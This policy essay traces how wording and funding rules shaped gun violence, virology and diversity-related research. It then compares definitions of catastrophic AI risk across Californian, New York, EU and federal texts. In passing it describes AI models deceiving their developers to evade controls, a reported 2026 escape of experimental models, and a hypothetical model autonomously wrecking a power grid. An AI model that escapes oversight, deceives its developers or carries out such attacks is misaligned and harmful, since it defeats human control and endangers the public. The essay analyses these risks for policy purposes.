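Researchers who depend on government grants have more to lose from a disfavored word than voters do. Officials can forbid spending on whatever the word describes, or search grant applications for the word. Applicants then stop using it, and some also give up the subject. NIST took a small step of this kind when it dropped "AI safety" from its research agreement. Longer records, including budgets and publication counts, exist for American gun research, virology and the screening of science grants.

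### Gun research and the Dickey Amendment

In 1992 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, set up a center for preventing injuries. The following year Arthur Kellermann and colleagues published a study, funded by the center, that found a higher risk of homicide in homes with a gun. The National Rifle Association called the agency biased and lobbied Congress to close the center. Congress kept it, but in 1996 Representative Jay Dickey of Arkansas added a condition to a spending bill: none of the center's money "may be used to advocate or promote gun control" (quoted in the Joint Economic Committee's *Gun Violence*).

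That sentence does not prohibit research, but it leaves unclear when a finding becomes advocacy. Suppose an epidemiologist finds that fewer teenagers kill themselves when parents lock up their guns. Publishing the finding is research, and campaigning for a law requiring locks is promotion. A paper that ends by recommending locks could count as either. Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues write in *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action* that the amendment left CDC officials and researchers uncertain what they could study.

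Congress also gave officials a reason to be cautious when it cut the CDC's budget by $2.6 million. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health notes that this was exactly what the agency had spent on gun research the year before. An official who approved a borderline grant put the agency's budget at risk and had nothing to gain, even if the law allowed the grant. In 2011 Congress extended the restriction to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research.

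*Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* (Chien, Gakh and colleagues, 2020) measured American papers on gun violence as a share of all papers in the relevant fields.

| Period | Average yearly change in the share | Federal restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1996 | +17.8% | None until 1996 |
| 1996–2002 | +3.0%, not clearly different from zero | CDC |
| 2002–2011 | −8.4% | CDC |
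| 2011–2018 | +20.4% | CDC and NIH |

Growth stopped in the year of the amendment, and by 2011 the share had fallen by more than half from its 2002 level. Clinical research stopped growing in 1996, while the social sciences, which had less reason to rely on the CDC, kept growing until 2001. These facts fit the view that the amendment deterred research. But the decline began only six years after the amendment, and the recovery began just as Congress extended the restriction, years before the health agencies had new money. Other funding and motives evidently mattered too. For example, the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting drew researchers to the subject, and California later funded its own research center.

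John Lott, who heads the Crime Prevention Research Center, told a House subcommittee that news reports were wrong to say the amendment had "stopped" research or imposed a "virtual ban" (Lott, 2019, *The Myth of the lack of Public Health Research on Firearms*). He is right that there was no ban, and researchers never stopped publishing. But if the amendment caused even part of the nine-year decline, its effect was still large.

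The Justice Department's research arm, the National Institute of Justice, was not subject to the amendment and continued to fund gun studies, but it paid for different research. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, found that 57 percent of the studies funded by health agencies dealt with suicide, compared with 7 percent of those funded by the institute. When the health agencies withdrew, research on shootings as crimes still had a federal funder, but research on suicide, which accounts for more than half of American gun deaths, lost most of its federal support.

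### Clarifying the phrase, then paying for the research

Officials twice tried to revive the research by clarifying what the wording allowed. In January 2013, after the Sandy Hook shooting, President Obama told the health agencies in a memorandum that they could study the causes of gun violence. According to *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*, the NIH had since funded only three studies explicitly about gun injuries. In March 2018, a line accompanying a spending bill noted that the health secretary had said the CDC "has the authority to conduct research on the causes of gun violence". Good Morning America pointed out that this left the original restriction in place. PolitiFact judged the line a real change, but not the repeal that one of its supporters described.

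In December 2019 President Trump signed a bill that gave the CDC and the NIH $25 million to share for gun violence research, half of what Democrats had wanted, as Marketplace's *Congress is funding gun violence research again* (2020) reported. Between 2020 and 2022 the two agencies awarded more than $150 million for research on preventing gun injuries, according to *Information Needs and Data Harmonization*.

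The Dickey sentence remained in force, unchanged, both when the CDC funded almost no gun research and when it and the NIH together spent about $50 million a year. The phrase deterred people because Congress had shown that it would punish the agency, and it deterred them much less once Congress was offering money. The 2018 line may have helped by giving officials something to cite, but the 2013 memorandum had offered a similar assurance with little effect.

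The renewed funding is not secure. *House Republicans Defund Critical Gun Violence Prevention Programs* (2025), a statement by the gun control advocacy group Giffords, reported that a House bill would have cut the $25 million to zero. Congress kept the funding for fiscal 2026, at $12.5 million for each agency, according to a letter from medical groups published by AANS, the American neurosurgeons' association. Renewed funding also cannot quickly replace the data that nobody collected during the gap. *Information Needs and Data Harmonization* quotes a description of the surviving data as "disordered and highly segmented", and fit only for narrow studies.

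### Which experiments count as "gain of function"

Literally, "gain of function" means any change that gives an organism a new ability. Bacteria that make human insulin have gained a function, and so has a bird flu virus that a laboratory has adapted to spread through the air between ferrets. Two teams announced such bird flu experiments in 2011, and some scientists feared that an escaped virus could start a pandemic. In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible through the air.

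The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing a narrower class of research involving "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A pathogen qualified only if it was likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death, and if enhancement had made it more transmissible or virulent. Officials now had a fairly precise technical term, but most other people kept using the old one.

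The difference became a national controversy after the Covid-19 pandemic began. Through the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance, the NIH had helped pay for experiments in Wuhan that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. At Senate hearings in 2021, Senator Rand Paul accused Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH's infectious disease institute, of having funded gain-of-function research, and Fauci denied it. Paul was using the broad meaning and Fauci the regulatory one. In May 2024 Lawrence Tabak, the NIH's principal deputy director, told a House subcommittee that the agency had funded such research in the generic sense, but not in the sense that required special review.

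Neither meaning could show whether the experiments were too dangerous. But once a denial depended on a definition that few listeners knew, the definition looked like an evasion. Critics also objected to who applied the definition. Reason (2025) reports that even the Biden administration's revised policy let funders such as the NIH decide which experiments needed stricter scrutiny.

President Trump's executive order of May 5, 2025, introduced the term "dangerous gain-of-function research" and a broader definition. Two days later, the NIH announced that it would not accept new applications for such research and intended to suspend some existing funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* said it was unclear whether the distinctions in earlier policies would survive. The government missed its September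 2025 deadline for a replacement policy by over ten months, so virologists had to plan under that uncertainty for more than a year.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), drops lists of regulated pathogens and bases its definition on what an experiment might do. It names seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, or changing which species it infects. Research meets the definition if it is intended to produce, produces or has a substantial risk of producing one of these outcomes, and also "could result in significant negative societal consequences".

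Without the last condition, the definition would cover adapting a virus to infect mice, a common step in testing vaccines. But that condition is also the vaguest part of the definition. The policy gives the example of an outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system cannot work properly, but people will disagree about how likely that outcome must be for an experiment to count as one that "could" cause it.

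Federal agencies may not fund research that meets the definition. An independent panel must review any proposal that only has the potential to meet it, ideally within 90 days. Scientists who misjudge their own work can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the panel may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project raises no concern. A virologist with a borderline idea can avoid the review and possible penalties by studying a virus of less scientific interest. But unlike a gun researcher in 1996, she will be able to submit the idea and get an answer. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies issue their guidance, which is due by January 2027, and the review system is in place.

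An expert quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) argued that existing safeguards already support safe science and asked what gap another committee would fill. The best reply is that the policy is meant to deter some research. An experiment on a virus can itself start an outbreak, whereas a survey of gun owners cannot cause a shooting. If the worst accident would kill millions of people, losing some harmless experiments may be acceptable. That argument supports a broad definition only to the extent that the extra experiments it covers carry a real risk.

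### Searching grants for forbidden words

In December 2017 the *Washington Post* reported that officials had told CDC budget analysts to avoid seven terms: "vulnerable", "entitlement", "diversity", "transgender", "fetus", "evidence-based" and "science-based". The CDC's director replied that the agency had no banned words. Later reports suggested that staff had meant the list as advice on getting a budget past Republicans in Congress. Such advice can work without a ban, because budget writers will leave out a word they expect to cost them funding.

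By 2025 officials could search for words on a far larger scale. In February, Michigan Public (2025) carried an NPR report that the National Science Foundation (NSF) was checking tens of thousands of grants against a list of hundreds of terms related to diversity. One researcher who studies how fatherhood changes the brain had written "diverse" and "underrepresented" in a proposal, because a sample of affluent white fathers living near a university would reveal little about fathers in general. A search for those words would not show whether they described a sampling method or a political commitment.

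The NIH denies having done the same. A health department spokesperson told Inside Higher Ed (2025) that claims of a banned words list, or of word searches to remove specific terms from grants, were "unequivocally false". Yet Government Executive (2026) reported in May that NIH staff had to certify whether a "text analysis tool" had flagged a grant. Nobody had given them the tool's list of words, so some compiled their own from grants that had run into trouble. Their list included "gender", "racism", "climate change" and "vaccine acceptance". Both accounts could be literally true if the agency flags words without banning them. The difference is small for applicants, and a secret list may deter them more than a published one because they have to guess which words to avoid.

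### Evidence that researchers changed their words

The best evidence about medical grants is a study of 17,701 NIH awards, summarized in BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024*. Researchers at Harvard Medical School counted how often the grant abstracts used words that news organizations had reported as sensitive, and found that the rate fell by 25 percent between January 2024 and June 2025.

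The sharpest fall, from 11.11 to 5.42 words per thousand, came between October and November 2024, before Trump took office and before anyone had reported a list, which makes a simple explanation difficult. Applicants had written most of those proposals months earlier. Some may have edited their abstracts after the election, but the mix of projects funded that month may also have differed.

A second comparison avoids that problem by using 1,967 grants that had an abstract in both years, so the project was the same and only the text could change. In 2025, flagged words disappeared from these abstracts at ten times the rate of other words. This is strong evidence of rewriting, though it does not show who did it. A Reuters report carried by Medthority (2025) says some scientists had censored themselves to improve their chances, while others said NIH officials had told them to delete the words.

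These figures cover awards rather than applications, so they combine changes in what applicants write with changes in what agencies fund. A count of NSF grants that mention "climate change", which Government Executive (2026) took from the news site Grist, has the same limitation. That count fell 83 percent, from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025. The NSF approved fewer climate projects, but mentions of "extreme weather" rose at the same time, which suggests that some researchers continued to study the subject under a different name.

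Supporters of the screening can misread such counts too. The Daily Signal's *Gravy Train Ends* celebrates that NSF funding for grants containing any of seven terms, including "equity", "gender" and "disparity", fell from $3.4 billion in 2021 to $400 million in 2025. Some of that money may have gone to similar work under new descriptions. The 2021 total was also a poor measure of political research, since it would have included a physicist's entire grant if one sentence promised to recruit underrepresented students.

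Economists post working papers before any journal or agency has approved the text, which offers a way to separate researchers' choices from those of funders. In *Science under Threat*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) collected 14,412 papers from 2020 to 2025. They used an AI model to distinguish sensitive uses of the flagged words from technical ones, since "equity" can mean shares in a company and "bias" can mean a statistical error. They then compared American universities that rely heavily on the NSF with those that do not.

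After the lists appeared, the probability that an abstract contained a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 7.5 percentage points more at the NSF-reliant universities. That is a large drop, since only 13.8 percent of all the abstracts contained such a word. Comparing the same authors over time gave a smaller drop of 4.6 points, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The main result hardly changed when Rohner and colleagues removed papers that acknowledged NSF money. Economists apparently worried about future grants, or about their universities' grants, even when the NSF had not funded the paper. But universities that rely on the NSF also faced canceled grants and proposed budget cuts in 2025, among other pressures, so the lists may not explain the whole drop.

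It is harder to show that researchers changed their topics. Rohner and colleagues also searched the full texts, where a change of topic should be visible, and found declines that were less certain than those in the abstracts. An economics paper usually takes more than a year to write, so most papers posted in early 2025 must have been under way before the lists existed. Researchers could reword an abstract or hold a paper back, but they could hardly have started a different project. Any effect on topics would appear later, as may have happened in gun research, where publications began to decline six years after the amendment.

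A guide for grant writers at Prairie View A&M University lists flagged terms but warns that replacing one can cause trouble with reviewers if the new term obscures the science or the population under study. "Women" and "caregivers", for instance, are different groups.

### From NMR to MRI

Scientists have also voluntarily dropped a word, "nuclear", to reassure the public. Physicists had used the term "nuclear magnetic resonance", or NMR, since the 1930s for how atomic nuclei absorb and release energy in a magnetic field. In the 1970s researchers built scanners that used this effect to make pictures of the body. "Nuclear" referred to the nuclei of hydrogen atoms in the patient, and the scanners used neither X-rays nor radioactive material.

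Hospitals began installing nuclear magnetic resonance machines soon after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, while campaigns against nuclear weapons were growing. *From Numbers to Pictures* (Joyce, 2006) draws on documents and interviews with four of the technology's developers. One of them, John Mallard, recalled that people associated "nuclear" with bombs and wars. Patients and people living near hospitals were wary, so American doctors and administrators promoted the name "magnetic resonance imaging" (MRI), which the rest of the world soon adopted.

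People often cite this name change as proof that a better name can calm the public. Joyce gives good evidence that doctors chose the new name for that reason, but reports no measurement of patients' fear before and after the change. Patients also had other reasons to accept the scanners, which gave doctors detailed pictures of soft tissue without radiation and became routine within a few years. The new name also favored radiologists because it emphasized images. Both they and specialists in nuclear medicine had a claim to the machines, and radiologists had largely won control of them.

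The change succeeded at least in that no organized opponent kept the old name in use. Chemists still say "NMR" when they analyze substances in test tubes, and nobody accuses hospitals of hiding the word "nuclear." The word was also misleading for patients, because it suggested a danger that was absent. Renaming research on dangerous viruses, or on AI that might escape control, would not correct a similar misunderstanding, because the danger is the reason for the research.

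### Private money and AI safety research

An official who wanted to stop federal AI safety research could use the same methods. A rule against funding work that "promotes AI doomerism" would be as vague as the Dickey Amendment, so a cautious program manager might reject a study of whether models deceive their testers. Word searches would also flag unrelated research. "Bias" is on the 2025 lists, but in machine learning it is also the standard term for a number that a neural network adjusts during training.

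AI researchers could get around a keyword search more easily than gun researchers can. Researchers can hardly describe a study of firearm injuries without mentioning firearms, but they can describe a test of whether a model obeys its operators as work on "reliability" or "security". A ban on the subject itself would be harder to avoid, just as renaming a virus experiment does not exempt it from the 2026 policy.

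The largest difference is that companies and private donors fund much of AI safety research, and a federal grant rule would not stop Anthropic or OpenAI from studying their own models. The NSF has paid for some academic work, including a $20 million program on safe learning systems that it began in 2023 with the donor then called Open Philanthropy. Such a rule would therefore affect university researchers more than industry researchers. If university researchers respond as the economists did, they may become cautious even in work that private donors fund.

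The government can put some pressure on private research too. The 2026 biology policy says that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research, including privately funded work, will require new legislation. But institutions that receive federal money must report such research even when somebody else pays for it. Institutions that receive no federal money are "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight, and refusing may affect their eligibility for future grants and contracts. Many AI companies sell to the government, so officials could make a similar threat without new legislation.

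Private funding also gives researchers reasons to tailor their wording. A donor worried about extinction may prefer a proposal that mentions it, and a company may prefer that its staff write about "reliability". Researchers have not measured this tailoring as they have measured the response to federal lists. Donors also cannot replace everything a government provides, such as the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model's advice on building a weapon would work. If federal support disappeared, AI safety research would depend more on the companies whose products it examines.

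## How risk concepts were written into law

Virologists can look up a definition, however vague, to see whether the government will fund an experiment. AI developers in the United States had nothing comparable until October 2023. Since then, drafters in Washington, Brussels, Sacramento and Albany have tried to define the dangers of advanced AI. They chose different terms and different criteria for what counts, so one law can cover an accident that another does not.

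### How a worry becomes a legal test

Drafters of an AI risk law must name the danger, list the harms it covers, set a threshold and assign a duty. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, calls the danger "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, lists three ways a model can create such a risk. It can give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It can carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight. It can also evade the control of its developer or user.

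The threshold is death or serious injury to "more than 50 people", or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* gives the figure as 50 or more, but exactly 50 deaths or serious injuries would not meet the casualty threshold. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The legislature also excluded lawful activity by the federal government and information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

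Most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must summarize their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller developers of frontier models publish a shorter report. Both groups must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

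The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Computing power is a rough measure of danger, because a smaller model trained on data about viruses might be more useful to a terrorist than a larger one trained on novels. But developers know roughly how much computing power they will use before training starts, whereas they may not discover what a model can do until months after its release. The legislature told California's Department of Technology to review the definition every year from 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check.

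### The definitions side by side

| Legal text | Name for the danger | Models covered | Level of harm | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | "Dual-use foundation model" | Reports due above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | "Serious risk" to security, the economy or public health | Report training plans and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
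| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Systemic risk" | Presumed above 10^25 operations | "Significant impact" on the EU market | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | In force |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | "Loss of control" and three other listed risks | Those with systemic risk | No figure | Assess each risk and decide whether it is acceptable | Voluntary |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | "Critical harm" | Above 10^26 operations costing over $100 million | Mass casualties or $500 million | Take reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Vetoed |
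| California SB 53, 2025 | "Catastrophic risk" | Above 10^26 operations | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Publish and follow a framework | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | "Catastrophic risk" | Above 10^26 operations | As in SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | "Adverse AI incident" | Above 10^26 operations | No figure | Take part in federal testing | In committee |
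| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | "Artificial superintelligence" and its "precursor" traits | Any with a listed trait | No harm required | Do not develop, possess, fund or deploy | Introduced |

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defined a kind of model rather than a kind of disaster. A model qualified if it could make weapons easier for non-experts to build, enable powerful cyberattacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". It qualified even if its developer had added safeguards to stop customers from using those abilities. Biden based the order's reporting requirement on an emergency production law, which is one reason developers had to give the government information but did not need its permission to release a model.

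European drafters took "systemic risk" from financial regulation, where it means that the failure of one bank can bring down others. In the AI Act it covers harm that can spread widely and that affects public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". Discrimination could therefore count, unlike in California. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has capabilities that create such risks, though its developer may argue otherwise. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, so the European rules cover more models.

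The phrase "alignment with human intent" appears in a recital of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles. Recitals help courts interpret the law but impose no duties. The code of practice, which independent experts wrote for companies to sign voluntarily, turned the idea into a risk that signatories have to assess. It calls this risk loss of control and defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It also covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Although the act defined the danger broadly, the code gives most attention to the severe risks that AI safety researchers study.

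The American texts treat loss of control differently. The bipartisan Hawley–Blumenthal bill's definition includes a system behaving contrary to its instructions or going beyond what its operators intended. Read literally, that covers a chatbot that writes 600 words when asked for 500. SB 53 does not define the phrase, but it requires developers to report a "loss of control" only if it kills or injures someone.

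Most people would call the 2026 escape of OpenAI's experimental models a loss of control, but it would not meet that condition because nobody died or was hurt. SB 53 would require a report on an escape that hurt nobody only if the models had also deceived their developer to get around its controls, in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe. Deception in tests designed to provoke it does not count. SB 1047 would have covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments to SB 53 limited some categories of incident to those "that actually result in harm".

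SB 53 has two definitions of "critical safety incident". Under the definition used for reporting, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) counts if it leads to death or injury. Under the one used for whistleblower protections, theft that leads only to property damage also counts. This wider definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not require their employer to report anything.

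### A cyberattack that does $700 million of damage

Suppose a criminal gang gives a frontier model hacking tools and tells it to extort money from a Californian electricity company. The model breaks into the network on its own, wrecks equipment and cuts off the power for three days. The attack causes $700 million in damage, all of it to property, and nobody is killed or injured. The model's developer earns billions of dollars a year and trained it with computing power worth $200 million, well over 10^26 operations.

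Under SB 1047, this would have been a critical harm. The final text of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), set the threshold for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure at $500 million in damage, and annual inflation adjustments would not yet have raised it close to $700 million. The developer would have had 72 hours to tell California's attorney general. If the attorney general could show that the developer's failure to take reasonable care had caused the damage, a court could have awarded damages and imposed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power, or $20 million.

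Under SB 53, the attack falls $300 million short of a catastrophe, so the model's developer does not have to report it unless the model also deceived the developer. A lawyer for the state might argue that an attack capable of doing $2 billion of damage was a catastrophic risk come true, even though engineers stopped it early, but the more natural reading is that the actual harm has to reach the threshold. If the gang did equal damage to a second electricity company a month later, the two losses would not be combined to reach the threshold, because SB 53 counts each incident separately, whereas SB 1047 counted "a series of cyberattacks" together.

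The developer could still be penalized under SB 53 for what it did before the attack. If it had promised in its published framework to watch for customers using the model to break into networks and failed to do so, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The risk of a penalty would be lower for a developer that had promised less.

New York's law uses the same threshold, so the attack would not qualify there either, and the law does not apply until January 2027. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation, developers must report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of determining or reasonably believing that it has occurred. California's deadline is 15 days.

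If the electricity company were in Germany, the developer would have to report the attack. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" includes serious harm to property. It sets no minimum amount, but $700 million would almost certainly qualify. The code of practice gives companies 15 days to report damage of this kind, but only two days if an incident causes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Lawyers could argue about whether a three-day power cut is irreversible.

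If the 2023 executive order had survived, it would have required nothing after the attack. But the model's hacking ability would have made it a dual-use foundation model, and the government might have learned of that ability earlier from the developer's test results. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill counts a threat to critical infrastructure as an adverse AI incident, and CongressDocket's summary of the bill's definitions mentions no minimum damage. Under the bill, the developer would have to give federal evaluators information about the model and could not lawfully release it without taking part in their program. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could make the model illegal for being able to carry out the attack, even if it never did so.

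The attack would have counted as a critical harm or adverse incident under a vetoed California bill and a federal bill that has not left committee, but it meets neither of the harm thresholds that American states have enacted.

### Why one California bill failed and the next passed

Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored both bills, gave the second one a milder title. The legislature also raised the property damage threshold from $500 million to $1 billion. Newsom vetoed the first bill and signed the second exactly a year later, but the bills also required very different things, so the different outcomes can't be attributed to wording alone.

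| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Not forbidden |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year | None required |
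| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation for a first harmful violation, 30 percent for later ones, plus damages | $1 million per violation |
| Anthropic's position | Benefits probably outweigh costs | Endorsed |

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only "the most expensive and large-scale models" and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model for something risky. He did not object to the phrase "critical harm" or the word "safe", and he agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

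Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 are hard to square with his signing SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold and places most of its duties on even fewer companies. Like SB 1047, it applies regardless of what customers use a model for. The two decisions are easier to reconcile given the difference in duties, because covering a harmless model matters less when the developer only has to publish a framework than when the law can block a release. The legislature also noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily.

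The companies' positions fit this explanation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would have exposed them to lawsuits for failing to take reasonable care. Anthropic criticized the original version and then cautiously supported the amended one. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI urged Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by following federal or European rules. The final law lets the state accept a federal standard, but only for reporting incidents.

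Opponents of SB 1047 did use language to attack it, though mostly through claims about what the bill would do. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* argues that potential misreadings of the text influenced the final amendments. One popular claim was that developers could go to prison if somebody misused their models. The bill had instead made it perjury to lie to the state about safety measures, but legislators removed that provision anyway.

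After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on frontier models. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Wiener then rewrote SB 53 around the report's emphasis on transparency. Because the bill followed advice Newsom had commissioned, he had a reason to sign it that he had lacked in 2024. The legislature kept cutting developers' duties after that. The Assembly committee's earlier amendments would have made developers disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency, but the enacted text omits even that disclosure.

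The new title accurately described the rewritten bill, so the title's effect cannot be measured separately from that of the rewrite. The term for the danger, however, became more alarming, from "hazardous capability" in an early draft of SB 1047 to "critical harm" in its final version and "catastrophic risk" in SB 53. If alarming language were enough to defeat a bill, SB 53 should have done worse. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called SB 53 a weaker sequel to SB 1047 and said it would make California the first US state to regulate catastrophic risk.

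New York comes closer to a test because its legislators kept the bill's title and changed its content. The RAISE in RAISE Act stands for "Responsible AI Safety and Education" (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The legislature passed the bill in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul objected to the compliance duties, writing in a memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*). According to the law firm Davis Polk, she approved it on the condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law.

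New York's Democratic governor signed the amendments in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version had lower fines than the original proposal and no longer required outside audits. "AI safety" stayed in the law's title, a year after Vance had dismissed the phrase in Paris. This suggests that the phrase was no obstacle for the governor, whose objections concerned what companies would have to do. It does not show how a Republican governor would have reacted to it.

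New York also had an example to copy in SB 53, which Newsom called a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. If both laws define "catastrophic risk" in the same way, a company that already follows California's rules can satisfy New York's with little extra work. The choice of words therefore mattered to the industry because of its effect on compliance work, not because of how the words sounded. California's Department of Technology must move toward any definition in federal law that serves the state law's purposes, and Congress could override the state law altogether. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by a Republican and a Democrat, opens with a part on governing frontier AI.

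### Banning superintelligence

On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation to ban artificial superintelligence, which does not yet exist as most researchers use the term. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the target as "machines humans cannot control". Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, instead defined it as systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. This second definition could cover a machine that obeys every human instruction.

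The words "match" and "broad range" set a low bar, because current models already do as well as most people at translation, programming, exam questions and many other tasks. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has a stricter definition. Its testing program would have to assess systems that can operate alone for long periods, equal or surpass people in most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape human control, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The sponsors of the ban may have noticed that their bar was too low. By the time they introduced the ban on September 23, it applied to AI that "exceeds human cognition across domains" or could destroy humanity, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

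Even with a higher bar for superintelligence, the bill would still ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which are traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article in a libertarian magazine, explains that the bill lists six such traits and that any one is enough for a system to be banned. Roll Call mentions the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans and modify one's own functions. A program that bluffs at poker can deceive humans, though a court might exclude it because it could hardly lead to superintelligence.

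Reason's main objection is that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current products, along with possessing or funding them, if its sponsors are right about what today's models can do. One trait the bill lists is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another concerns hacking. In their press release, Sanders and Casar warned that today's models can already "automate research to build smarter AI" and get around restrictions to break into computers. Reason also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its research. People could dispute whether doubling the pace "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill does not qualify "automate."

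The sponsors could reply that they intend to cover current models. They consider those models dangerous, and the bill would pause advanced development anyway until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules. But a model with a banned trait would remain illegal after the pause ended. Casar has also said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hopes AI will bring medical breakthroughs. The general-purpose models he would ban for their hacking skills may be the same ones researchers want to use for medicine.

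The penalties make the uncertainty more serious. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call "the corporate death penalty". According to Reason, the criminal penalties also apply to people who act recklessly without intending to break the law. Developers often discover a model's abilities only by testing it after they have built it, so an engineer may not know in advance whether a model will have a forbidden trait.

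Some people who share the sponsors' fears think the ban goes too far. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent ban that binds only the United States. He had told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

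In November Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. He thought it might attract some Republicans. The term "recursive self-improvement" appears once in the existing bill, undefined, so the drafters would have to decide how much of the work AI may do. A ban on any AI contribution would cover all the engineers who already use models to write code for the next model, while a ban on research without human involvement would miss a company that kept one person to approve every step.

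### Extinction and the figure of 50 deaths

Bostrom distinguished existential risks from other risks by humanity's inability to recover from them. SB 53 drops this distinction by setting its threshold at 50 casualties. It treats both a cyberattack that injures 51 people and an event that kills everyone as catastrophes, and does not require more precautions against the second. Its alternative threshold, a billion dollars in damage, is less than the damage from many hurricanes. Legislators who had never thought about extinction, or who considered the idea absurd, could vote for this definition.

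The requirement of a single incident excludes other dangers. If governments and companies gradually handed so many decisions to AI that people could no longer take them back, humanity would have lost control of its future, but there might be no single incident to report. The requirement also excludes harms that AI ethics researchers study, such as a lending system that wrongly refuses a million applicants.

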